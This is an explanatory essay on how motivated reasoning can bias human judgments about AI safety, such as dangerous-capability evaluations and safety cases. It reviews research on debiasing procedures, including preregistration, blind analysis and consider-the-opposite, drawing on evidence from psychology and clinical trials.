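# Which debiasing procedures reduce motivated reasoning in AI safety judgments

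## What motivated reasoning is and how it enters a safety judgment

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish for a particular conclusion changes how they seek, weigh or check evidence, usually without their noticing. Psychologists have mostly studied it in people with everyday stakes, such as smokers reading about the risks of smoking or fans explaining away a defeat. It matters here because the people who judge whether an AI system is safe often have a stake in the answer, such as a release date, a career, or a public position they would have to take back.

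Debiasing procedures, which researchers in several fields have developed, are steps people add to a judgment to reduce a known bias. A scientist can write down the analysis and the decision rule before seeing results (preregistration). A reviewer can ask how the same evidence would look if it pointed the other way (consider-the-opposite). A team can imagine that its plan has already failed and list the reasons (a premortem), or appoint a devil's advocate or a red team to argue against the conclusion. Experimenters have tested these procedures on many topics but very little on AI safety judgments, so most claims about how they work there are inferences.

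### Three judgments, and who wants which answer

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A researcher's own estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is less formal than either.

Motivated reasoning can bias a safety judgment in either direction, and nobody can infer the direction from a person's job title. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer a reassuring answer, because a low score on a dangerous-capability test lets a release go ahead, and the engineer who writes the safety case usually works for the company that wants the release. Plenty of people also have reasons to prefer an alarming answer. An outside evaluator may get more attention for finding a dangerous capability than for finding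 nothing. If the risk turned out to be small, a safety researcher who has spent ten years warning about catastrophe would have to accept that much of that work was unnecessary. The same researcher presumably also hopes to live to old age, which is a reason to want the risk to be small.

Davies and Roy-Stang discuss bias in both directions in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), a review covering developers, safety researchers and policymakers. They suggest, for example, that frequent doom-laden headlines could make people overestimate AI's dangers, and that repeated company assurances could make people underestimate them. These predictions are based on research on other topics, and the review proposes experiments to test them.

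### What the term covers

The modern account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who defined a motive in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) as any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning turns out. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer, and that goal affects which memories, rules and arguments come to mind.

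People who want to reach a conclusion still try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they tend to give up the conclusion if they can't. This makes the bias hard to notice from the inside. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity". Every piece of the case may be sound, but the person doesn't notice that they would have found different pieces if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

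In an experiment by Kunda and William Klein, participants saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of history trivia. Some expected to play a game with him as their partner, and others expected to play against him. Those who expected to play against him rated him as less able than the others did, because they thought the average student was better at the task and that luck played a larger part in it. They still rated him above average, since a perfect score is hard to explain away completely. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so earlier beliefs can't account for the gap. Someone could offer the same two reasons after a model does unexpectedly well on a test of hacking skill.

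Some other faults lead to similar mistakes, and a remedy for one may not fix the others. Confirmation bias means favouring evidence that fits an existing belief, whether or not one wants it to be true. A researcher who expects and dreads catastrophe may still read every ambiguous result as a bad sign, and removing her financial interests would not change that. Overconfidence means being surer than one's accuracy warrants. Someone can learn to widen "1 to 3%" to "0.5 to 6%" and still keep a central estimate that is too low because of wishful thinking. Deliberate misreporting means knowing the honest figure and giving a different one. Audits and penalties may help with that, but self-questioning won't, since the person already knows the honest figure.

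### Where the wish acts

A team testing whether a new model can break into company networks can go wrong before it runs any tests, when it chooses which question to ask. "Can the model complete an attack alone?" and "Does the model make a moderately skilled attacker faster?" are both reasonable questions, and the answer could be no to one and yes to the other for the same model. Davies and Roy-Stang point out that developers may set narrow safety goals around the most obvious harms and miss the rest. This can happen without motivated reasoning, simply because those harms come to mind first. But a team that wants the model to look safe is more likely to keep the narrow question once somebody has proposed it.

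Motivated reasoning can next enter the search for evidence, both in memory and in outside sources. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, reports that people remember congenial information somewhat better, but the average effect is small and varies a lot between studies. People also prefer to read things that agree with them, and even clinical psychologists have shown this preference when making diagnoses. But people sometimes seek out opposing material in order to rebut it, so having read the other side's papers is weak evidence of an open mind.

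Motivated reasoning has its clearest effects when people evaluate the evidence they have found. In an experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies with different methods, one finding that it deterred crime and the other finding the opposite. Each side was harder on the methods of the unwelcome study, citing problems such as sample size and missing controls. Kunda notes that after reading a single study, but before receiving a list of criticisms, participants on both sides moved toward its conclusion. They accepted unwelcome evidence when they had no ready way to refute it.

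In a later experiment by Kunda and a colleague on caffeine and disease, readers with a reason to reject the finding listed fewer strengths in the research and rated its methods as less sound. They could still tell its strong parts from its weak parts, but they rated both lower. A team running a capability evaluation does something similar when it responds to a surprisingly high score by looking for a bug, or for test answers that leaked into the training data, but reports a low score without checking. Each of those checks is good practice, but running them on only one kind of result introduces bias. An evaluator who hopes to find danger can make the opposite mistake by re-running every low-scoring test with better prompts and leaving the high scores alone.

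Then somebody has to turn the results into a finding, and there is usually more than one defensible way to do it. The team could report the average success rate per attempt, or the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. It could also drop tasks that look broken. Kunda describes an experiment in which people read about a hit-and-run accident and a witness who said the car was green. People normally ignore how common green cars are when they estimate the chance that the witness is right, although they should take it into account. When the experimenters asked them to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, they did use that statistic, and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare, which helped their client. Kunda cautions that playing a lawyer may simply have made people think harder, which the design can't rule out.

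Finally, the team has to stop reasoning at some point. Kunda discusses a theory by Arie Kruglanski and colleagues that a directional goal works largely by "freezing" the reasoning at a particular point. A person could do every step correctly and still end up biased by stopping as soon as they reached a comfortable answer and continuing whenever they hadn't.

Psychologists still dispute whether wanting a conclusion to be true also distorts the last step of reasoning, when a person revises a belief after weighing the evidence. Hutmacher and colleagues report arguments that the apparent effect is a statistical artefact, as well as a rebuttal of those arguments.

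Being careful may not protect people much from motivated reasoning. Kunda suspected that when people want a particular answer, also wanting to be accurate may often increase their bias, because they think more and so find more justifications for that answer. In 1990 nobody had seriously tested this, and the evidence since then is mixed. Some studies associate better scientific reasoning with less motivated reasoning, while others find that able people use their ability to defend what they already thought.

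### Small shadings multiply

Motivated reasoning can greatly lower a risk estimate without a large distortion at any one step. Suppose someone estimates a risk by multiplying ten probabilities, such as that the model has the capability, that somebody tries to misuse it, and that the safeguards fail. If the unbiased estimate of each is 80%, the product is 0.8^10, or about 10.7%. Now suppose motivated reasoning lowers each estimate by a tenth, to 72%. Few reviewers would object to 72% instead of 80% on questions this uncertain, but the product falls to about 3.7%, roughly 35% of the unbiased figure.

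The product is so far off because all ten estimates are shaded in the same direction. If five ran 10% high and five ran 10% low, the product would still be about 95% of the unshaded figure. Ordinary errors partly cancel in this way, but motivated reasoning shifts the estimates toward the same preferred conclusion, so the errors compound.

The effect of shading also depends on how the estimate is structured. When the total risk is a sum over separate routes to disaster, shading every route down by 10% lowers the total by only 10%. When probabilities are multiplied, shading can inflate a risk as easily as shrink it. Suppose ten things must all go right, each with a probability of 95%. The chance that they all do is about 60%, which leaves a 40% risk. If a pessimist lowers each probability by a tenth, to 85.5%, the risk rises to 79%. The 10% is only an illustration, and real people surely shade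 some steps more than others, but a reviewer who approves each number separately could still miss most of the problem.

### Why the bias is hard to prove

Suppose an engineer dismisses an alarming test result. She wants the model to be safe, and after months of working with it she also believes that it is. Either the desire or the belief would lead her to dismiss the result, so her reaction doesn't show which one caused it. Psychologists call this the observational equivalence problem and have argued about it for decades, because people so often already believe what they want to be true.

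The engineer may also be right to discount the result. If she has good evidence for her belief, a contrary result is more likely than usual to contain a mistake, and it makes sense to look for one. A physicist who measures something travelling faster than light should check the equipment. But this defence is only as good as the earlier evidence. If she formed her belief by being selective about which sources to trust, she is now using that belief to justify being selective again. Hutmacher and colleagues add that experiments can't settle how much extra suspicion is reasonable, because that is a question about what people ought to do. They also note that in many studies nobody knows what an unbiased set of answers would look like.

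Researchers have tried to separate the effects of wishes and beliefs. In one of Kunda's own studies, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article on its dangers for women. Men showed no such pattern, though they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. Women showed it only when the article described the danger as serious. Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto made a more recent attempt, which Hutmacher and colleagues single out. They asked people separately what they believed about a policy and what they wanted, and had some of them rate a study's methods without knowing its results. They found that beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias.

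Thaler (2022) used a cleaner method in *The Fake News Effect*. Participants answered factual questions with numerical answers, such as the US murder rate at the end of Obama's presidency. Each gave a median guess, meaning a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them the true answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants did not know which, and had to estimate the chance that the source was True News.

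A person who reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, learns nothing about the source from such a message. Call the prior chance of True News p. True News says "greater" exactly when the answer lies above the guess, and Fake News says it exactly when the answer lies below. The participant has just declared those two cases equally likely. So both sources have a probability of 1/2 of sending "greater", and the estimate should stay at p. The same goes for "less". Thaler's general formula, in log-odds, comes to this:

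logit P(True News | message) = logit p + log(½ ÷ ½) + φ × (pull of the wish)

The middle term is zero. The coefficient φ measures how much the wish sways a person's judgment, and it is also zero for a Bayesian. The experimenter builds the message around each participant's own guess, so strong prior views on crime and a general reluctance to change one's mind don't affect the comparison. If people trust one message more than the other, the wish is the natural explanation.

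In 7,902 ratings on political topics, 897 Americans with a party preference trusted messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6 points). Ratings on neutral topics fell in between. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics, and also when the message concerned the participant's own score. On the political questions, participants trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News, because their wrong guesses tended to err in the direction they preferred and Fake News messages pointed further in that direction. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

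Thaler also tested whether participants had gamed the payments by misreporting their first guess. Guesses in the opening round, made before anyone knew that a rating would follow, scored about the same as later ones, which is evidence against gaming. The pattern doesn't look like people cheering for their party either, because cheering would already have affected the first guess, and the half of participants who got a chance to revise their guesses moved more readily in their party's direction. Thaler connects the bias to overconfidence too. Ranges that should have contained the right answer half the time contained it less often, especially for strong partisans.

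The nine-point effect is moderate, and it comes from online workers answering questions about American politics for a chance at a $10 bonus. The design would work for almost any factual question with a numerical answer, so someone could use it on evaluators who forecast a model's score on a hacking test. It would not work for the probability of an AI catastrophe, because the experimenter has to know the true answer to send a true or false message.

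### Thin evidence, and the charge of bias

Hutmacher and colleagues tentatively suggest that the main condition for motivated reasoning is relevance to a person's identity. A coffee drinker may resist bad news about coffee mainly because being a coffee drinker is part of who she is, and less because she wants another cup. They don't consider this settled, since similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks that have nothing to do with the self. Ambiguous evidence also makes motivated reasoning more likely, because people can more easily interpret it the way they prefer. But people still need a plausible justification for what they believe, and some errors in daily life quickly have consequences. An athlete gains little from overestimating her talent if the next race will prove her wrong.

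Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans intend, have applied this reasoning to their own field. They argue that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence, and that there is very little direct evidence about how systems that don't exist yet will behave. A view on the matter rests on a long series of judgment calls, the same wish can influence each of them, and no outcome will soon show whether the view was right.

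Very thin evidence, however, may limit motivated reasoning. Kunda discusses an experiment in which men expecting a date with a woman learned almost nothing about her beyond her tastes in things like food and colours. They rated her no more likable than did men who expected only a brief meeting, although earlier studies with richer descriptions had found a difference. Kunda takes this to mean that people need some information to build the conclusion they want. If so, the risk of motivated reasoning is greatest when there is plenty of suggestive evidence but very little that is decisive. The debate about AI risk fits this description, with hundreds of arguments, analogies and small experiments to choose from.

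The idea of motivated reasoning is easy to use against opponents. Anyone can say that a lab employee thinks AI is safe because of the salary, or that a safety researcher thinks it is dangerous because of the reputation. Neither remark bears on whether AI is dangerous, since people often want things that are also true. Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties shape beliefs about science, says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that the research ought to be humbling, unless we see the bias only in those who disagree with us. This worry about misuse seems right, because what people say and do looks the same whether it comes from a wish or a belief, so an accuser can rarely show that a particular opponent is biased. But it doesn't weaken the case for procedures that apply to everyone, whichever answer they would like. Giving every surprising score the same checks, for example, requires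 no theory about anyone's motives.

### How to tell whether a procedure works

A debiasing procedure can look effective just because it makes people sound more modest. Some older experiments that Kunda reviews show how to distinguish this from better judgment. Philip Tetlock told participants that they would have to justify their views to others, then asked them to judge someone's attitudes from that person's behaviour. People usually infer too much from behaviour that the person had little choice about. Participants who expected to justify themselves made milder judgments in those cases, but not when the person had acted freely. General caution would have made both kinds of judgment milder. In a later study by Tetlock and Jae Il Kim, the same expectation made people more accurate at predicting a stranger's answers to a personality test, and also less overconfident.

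Expecting to justify a judgment does not always improve it. In a third experiment, people who expected to justify themselves thought harder but gave more weight to irrelevant details, and their predictions got worse. Timing also mattered, because the expectation reduced bias when people learned of it before they saw the evidence but had no effect when they learned of it afterwards.

Whether a debiasing procedure changes a judgment is a separate question from whether it makes the judgment more accurate or only lowers the confidence people state. Suppose a team puts the risk of a release at 2%, runs a premortem, and raises the estimate to 5%. The new estimate is an improvement only if 5% is nearer the truth. If the team stays at 2% but says it feels less sure, the premortem may have reduced some overconfidence without reducing the effect of motivated reasoning on the estimate.

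Accuracy is much easier to check for some of these judgments than for others. A better test can check a forecast of what a model can do. Reviewers of a safety case may find a flaw that its writers missed, or miss one that is discovered later. A personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe may never be checked against an outcome that anyone could learn from, so evidence that a debiasing procedure improves such estimates has to come from how the same people, or similar people, do on questions whose answers can be checked.

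## Writing down the test and the decision rule before the results

A preregistration is a dated plan that researchers write before they see the results. It helps mainly when they turn data into a finding, because researchers who have already seen the data can tell which defensible method gives the answer they want.

### What a plan has to fix

Suppose a company will delay a model's release if the model solves at least half of 40 hacking tasks. It solves 21 (52.5%). Somebody then notices that three tasks look broken, and the model solved all three. Without them the score is 18 out of 37 (48.6%), and the release goes ahead. A team hoping to find danger could instead start from 19 out of 40 (47.5%), drop three tasks that the model failed, and report 19 out of 37 (51.4%). Either team may be right that the tasks are broken, but it looked for broken tasks when it already knew which ones it wanted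 to remove.

A plan prevents this only if it is specific. For the hacking test, the difference might look like this:

| Item | Entry that leaves room | Entry that binds |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model may have some hacking skill | The model can solve at least half of these tasks |
| Measure | Success at hacking | A task counts as solved if the model retrieves a hidden file in any of ten attempts |
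| Sample | A range of tasks | These 40 tasks, ten attempts each, no extra runs |
| Exclusions | We will remove faulty tasks | We drop a task only if two engineers who haven't seen the model's results agree that it can't be solved as built |
| Analysis | Standard methods | Tasks solved, divided by tasks kept |
| Threshold | Substantial ability | 50% |
| Action | The result will inform the release decision | At 50% or more, the release waits for new safeguards |

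Psychologists who audit preregistrations look for most of these items. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked plans for a research question, variables and how to measure them, a sample size, a procedure and a statistical model. They also compared exclusion rules. None of their items covers what anyone will do about the result, presumably because a psychology paper normally ends with a claim. The plan for a safety test needs the last row too, because the test normally leads to a decision.

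### Which steps it blocks

Scientists usually call a result statistically significant if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A researcher who tests a useless drug on one outcome therefore has about a 5% chance of a false positive. If she measures ten unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one is significant, her chance rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Naming the one outcome she will test in advance brings it back to 5%.

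Naming the threshold in advance keeps a team from choosing one that suits its results. Daniël Lakens's textbook chapter *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* quotes the biostatistician Irwin Bross, who thought a round number like 5% was useful because nobody could suspect a researcher of having picked it to prove a point. Fixing the sample size in advance also keeps a team from collecting data only until the answer looks right.

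A preregistered plan does much less to prevent bias in the choice of question. A team could specify every detail in advance and still guarantee a reassuring score by choosing 40 tasks far too hard for any current model, or seek an alarming one by choosing 40 easy tasks.

The results also remain open to interpretation. *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* lists common ways researchers respond when a programme turns out not to work. Some don't publish, some search for a subgroup that benefited, and some predict that the benefit will appear later. An evaluation team with an unwelcome score could similarly decide that the tasks were unrealistic after all. The action row limits the damage by settling what the score means for the release, but people can still believe what they like about the model.

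### What changed when researchers began to register

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials had registered their outcomes on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. Twelve of the later trials also found a significant benefit on another heart-related outcome. Without registration, their investigators might have reported that outcome as the main result.

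Preregistration came in around 2000, so anything else that changed around then could also explain the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show cause. They ruled out a shift from comparing new drugs with placebos to comparing them with effective treatments, because the share of trials using placebos barely changed. They had more trouble ruling out improvements in ordinary heart care, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials.

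Their list of trials raises two further doubts. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, while later trials mostly counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes, which are harder to prevent. This difference doesn't explain much of the drop, because among trials that counted such events, about 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards. More seriously, 12 of the 25 later trials began before the 1997 law that created the registry, so they can't have registered there before they started. Some may have registered when much of the data was already in.

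Very large trials in general also have a low success rate, though it is higher than 8%. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, and 33 (about 28%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome.

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish it, whatever the results, before anyone collects data. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), the psychologists Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared registered reports with ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports.

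Researchers could reach 96% positive results by adjusting their analyses until something worked, or by not publishing studies that failed. Registered reports discourage both, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the problem was biased analysis. Researchers may also choose registered reports when they already doubt the hypothesis.

Ordinary preregistration, without the advance review, has a much weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a badge or prize for preregistration with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The paper predicted that the preregistered studies would have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but it found none of these differences.

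More recently, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined 2,006 sports science papers from 2024 in *The Uptake of Preregistration*. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 61 of 134 preregistered studies (45%) and in 608 of 1,072 others (57%). Bennett and colleagues call this gap negligible, but the hypothesis failed outright in 28% of the preregistered studies and 15% of the others.

Researchers could settle the causal question by randomly assigning some teams to preregister, but they rarely run such experiments. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* reviewed 105 studies of many reforms, including preregistration, and only 5 were randomized experiments. The case for preregistration therefore depends mostly on the logic that people who follow a fixed plan can't choose their analysis after seeing the results. It is easier to check whether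 people follow their plans.

### How often people follow their plans

Claesen and colleagues collected the 38 plans from every article that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They excluded four because they couldn't tell for certain which document was the final plan, and seven because the plan lacked basics such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, 2 followed their plan completely and 1 disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one departure that the article didn't fully disclose. Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion rules (12). A team could use these choices to move a score from 52.5% to 48.6%.

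Many departures were probably harmless, and some improve a study. One team in the sample reported that it had excluded four extra participants who had plainly ignored the instructions, and that keeping them changed none of the results. Readers can judge a change like that only if the team discloses it.

Larger audits have found similar problems. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology*, examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed deviations were frequent, with no improvement over time. Longer templates tended to produce more usable plans. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, more than half added a new one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction.

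In medicine this is usually called outcome switching. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without declaring them. *COMPare* counted any declared change as correct, so these figures reflect only undeclared changes.

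Carelessness alone would produce many discrepancies, but it wouldn't favour one kind of result. There is some evidence that outcome switching favours significant or positive results. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies had checked whether switching favoured significant results, and it did in half the trials. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, describes a 2024 study of stroke trials in which negative findings tended to be left out and positive findings tended to be added. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would deliberate misreporting or researchers' knowledge that journals prefer positive results.

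Other audits show that adherence varies widely between fields. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues found that 93 of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis had registered either a different hypothesis or none. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* covers 42 studies that tracked health measures before and after an intervention. In 31 of them, the reported outcomes differed from the protocol, and authors gave a reason for only 28% of the discrepant outcomes. Adherence was better in reviews of light therapy research. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* reports that 29 of 129 registered reviews departed from their protocols, only 6 of them in a major way.

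### A retracted paper about preregistration

In November 2023, *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick et al., 2023) appeared to provide direct evidence that preregistration worked. Four laboratories had tested 16 new findings using large samples, preregistration and open materials, and the findings held up well when the laboratories repeated the experiments. One coauthor directed the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes preregistration, and the center announced the paper under the headline *The reforms are working*.

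The paper stated that all its analyses were preregistered. Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, replied that the main analysis wasn't in the preregistered plan. The project had set out to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink, and it found no such decline. The published article put most of that result in a supplement and reported the replication rate instead.

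In *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023) searched the project's public files and found planning documents from 2018 and 2019, but neither appeared to describe the main analysis. Critics also objected that the paper counted as a replication any repeat that reached significance in the predicted direction, including laboratories' repeats of their own findings.

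*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024 after investigating for more than seven months, partly because the preregistration was missing and people who already knew the data had chosen the measures and analyses. Hullman (2024), a reviewer in the investigation, says in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that peer reviewers had warned the authors about missing details years earlier. She admits she had wanted to give such respected authors the benefit of the doubt.

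Even a properly registered analysis couldn't have shown that preregistration caused the high replication rate, because the laboratories used all of the recommended practices at once. So the retracted paper was weaker evidence than it looked, and its retraction leaves open whether preregistration works. The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on Hullman's post, pointed out that journals would have to retract huge numbers of papers if they applied the same standard to all of them. He also thinks preregistration can improve good science but can't make bad science good.

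The authors included some of the best-known advocates of preregistration, so inexperience is a poor explanation for what went wrong. Outsiders could find the problem because the plans were public and dated, but they found it only after the authors, peer reviewers and editors had all let the claim through.

### Who can see the plan

A private plan, such as a dated note on a team's shared drive, can still help an honest person. If she remembers expecting a low score, she can look up what she wrote. But outsiders can't check the plan, and nothing stops a team from editing it or writing three plans and keeping the one that fits the results.

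Outsiders can make the comparison when the plan is public and time-stamped. Claesen and colleagues required a plan to be permanent, read-only, dated, public, easy to identify and stored by a third party. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of each entry. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) used those versions to look for changes in the registered outcomes of 54 trials.

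Public plans also let readers notice studies that are never published. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, the psychologist Peter Clayson and his team found 385 preregistered studies that record the brain's electrical activity, of which 92 had so far led to a published paper. Some of the others may be unfinished.

Noticing a change doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals 58 letters about misreported trials, of which the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Similarly, a dated copy of an AI developer's published threshold lets outsiders see a later revision but doesn't prevent it.

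Having other people review a plan in advance can reveal that a test is too easy or too vague to answer the question, which the other two kinds of plan usually don't catch. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that reviewers of a registered report judge whether the study can answer a worthwhile question before anyone collects data. After that, the researchers can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval. The promise of publication also reduces their stake in the result.

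Even so, only 15 of the 92 published studies in Clayson's sample, which included registered reports, followed their plans in full. Clayson suspects busy researchers don't bother to report small changes, and doesn't take the figure as a sign of fraud.

### Hiding the result from the analyst

A plan can't anticipate everything. If software fails, participants misunderstand instructions, or a statistical method turns out not to suit the data, somebody has to make a new decision after seeing the results. Blind analysis hides the results until those decisions are final. Physicists have used it for years, and the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter have urged other sciences to adopt it.

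Suppose a model's score on the hacking test is 52% and the threshold is 50%. Before the analyst sees the score, a colleague adds a secret random number to it, say −9, so she sees 43%. She then finds a possible fault in the scoring software. Correcting it would lower the score by four points, to 39% on her screen and 48% in reality. She has to decide whether it is a fault without knowing that the correction would take the model below the threshold. After she finishes every check, the colleague removes the secret number and the team reports the score, whatever it is.

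This makes it hard to stop checking as soon as the answer is comfortable, because she doesn't know what the answer is. She can still see that the correction lowers the score, and if she wants the model to look safe, she may be too quick to accept it. When a study compares two groups, such as a model with and without a new safeguard, a colleague can hide the direction as well by labelling the two sets of results A and B at random. The analyst can then decide which runs to throw out without knowing whether a decision that favours A makes the safeguard look better or worse. If the safeguard has an obvious effect on the model's answers, she may be able to guess which set is which.

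Blind analysis also helps with uneven checking. Lakens retells the confession of a researcher named Friedlander, who calculated how reliable his measurements were and got disappointingly low figures. He repeated the arithmetic more carefully, and the new figures were all high. He doubted that he would have checked at all if the first figures had pleased him. The second calculation may well have been correct, but he would probably have missed an error that made his measurements look more reliable. Preregistering the analysis wouldn't have prevented this, since he used the same method both times. If he hadn't known whether the figures were good or bad, he would have had no reason to check low figures more carefully than high ones.

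The two procedures work well together. A team can preregister the question, the threshold and the action, and leave unforeseen decisions about messy data to someone who can't see the result. Keeping the result hidden is hard in practice, because engineers who watch a model break into a network already know roughly how it did. The people who run the test therefore can't also be the blind analysts.

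## Asking how you would judge the evidence if the opposite were true

Preregistration and blind analysis only work if someone sets them up before anyone knows the result. Many safety judgments begin later, when an engineer has already read the test report and has to write up what it means. She can still use consider-the-opposite, which means asking herself how she would treat the same evidence if it had pointed the other way, or why her conclusion might be wrong.

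### An instruction to be fair and an instruction to imagine

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested the idea in two experiments in *Considering the opposite*. One used the capital punishment task described earlier, in which people on each side had judged the study they disliked more harshly. Some participants were told to "weigh all the evidence in a fair and impartial manner". Others were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have given the same rating if the study had produced the opposite result.

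Most people who are told to be fair think they already are. A reader can complain about a small sample and still feel impartial. Asking her how she would judge the evidence if the opposite were true gives her a specific task. She has to imagine the same small sample with a result she likes, and notice whether she would still complain.

The other experiment looked at how people test an impression of someone's personality. A person who suspects that a stranger is outgoing might ask about parties and friends, questions that would make most people sound outgoing. Considering that the stranger might be shy suggests different questions.

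In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the appeal to fairness did. Lord and colleagues also tried replacing the instruction with materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. They point out that the appeal to fairness hinted more strongly at what the experimenters wanted. If participants had only been trying to please the experimenters, that appeal should have worked at least as well.

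Their explanation, which they trace back to Francis Bacon, is that people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Experiments on other biases fit this account. People are less likely to think a past event was predictable after they explain how things could have turned out differently, and less overconfident after they list arguments against their own answers.

If that explanation is right, the procedure helps people notice what they overlooked, but that may not be enough to correct motivated reasoning. Someone who wants a conclusion to be true can consider the opposite and then find a reason to dismiss it. The capital punishment experiment can't settle this, because its participants already had both beliefs and wishes about the issue.

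### Litigants who listed their own weaknesses

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 business students and randomly assigned them to be plaintiff or defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages of background, testimony and witness reports. Each student guessed how much a judge who read the same material had awarded, and earned a reward for a close guess. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's figure of $30,560 applied. The money converted into points toward their grades in a negotiation class.

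Since the plaintiff was chosen at random, the two sides should have made the same guess on average. A systematic gap between them has to come from the role.

In 23 of the 49 pairs, both students also read a short note after the case materials. The note said that disputants often don't think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case, and so the judge's ruling surprises them. The students then listed the weaknesses in their own cases.

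| Average result | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Five-minute periods needed to settle | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

This is among the closest tests of consider-the-opposite on motivated judgment, and the effect was large. The list changed what people did as well as what they wrote down. Without it, 9 of 26 pairs failed to settle, compared with 1 of 23 with it.

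Babcock and colleagues conclude that the students who made a list showed no self-serving bias in their guesses. That conclusion is a little too strong for 23 pairs. The standard error on the remaining gap is about $6,100, so the true gap could plausibly be from about −$8,000 to $17,000. Making the list very probably reduced the bias, but much of it may have remained.

A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy. If plaintiffs guess $50,000 and defendants guess $28,000, at least one side is wrong, but the gap would close if the defendants moved up to $50,000, which is much further from the judge's award than their first guess. Babcock and colleagues report the gap between the two sides but not how far each side was from the award.

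### Telling people about the bias

Babcock and colleagues had already tried telling disputants about the bias, but this changed neither the size of the bias nor the rate of settlement. Disputants who knew about the bias expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) prints a longer version of the 1997 note, which also told the students that plaintiffs' answers in earlier experiments were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. So the students got a warning along with the request for a list. The warning alone had had no effect before, so the list is the more likely cause, but the experiment didn't separate the two.

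Considering the other side's view in general doesn't seem to be enough either. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Loewenstein tried having people write an essay about the other side's point of view, which didn't work, and having them list the holes in their own case, which "helped a bit". This is possibly because a person can describe an opponent's opinion at length without admitting any weakness in her own case.

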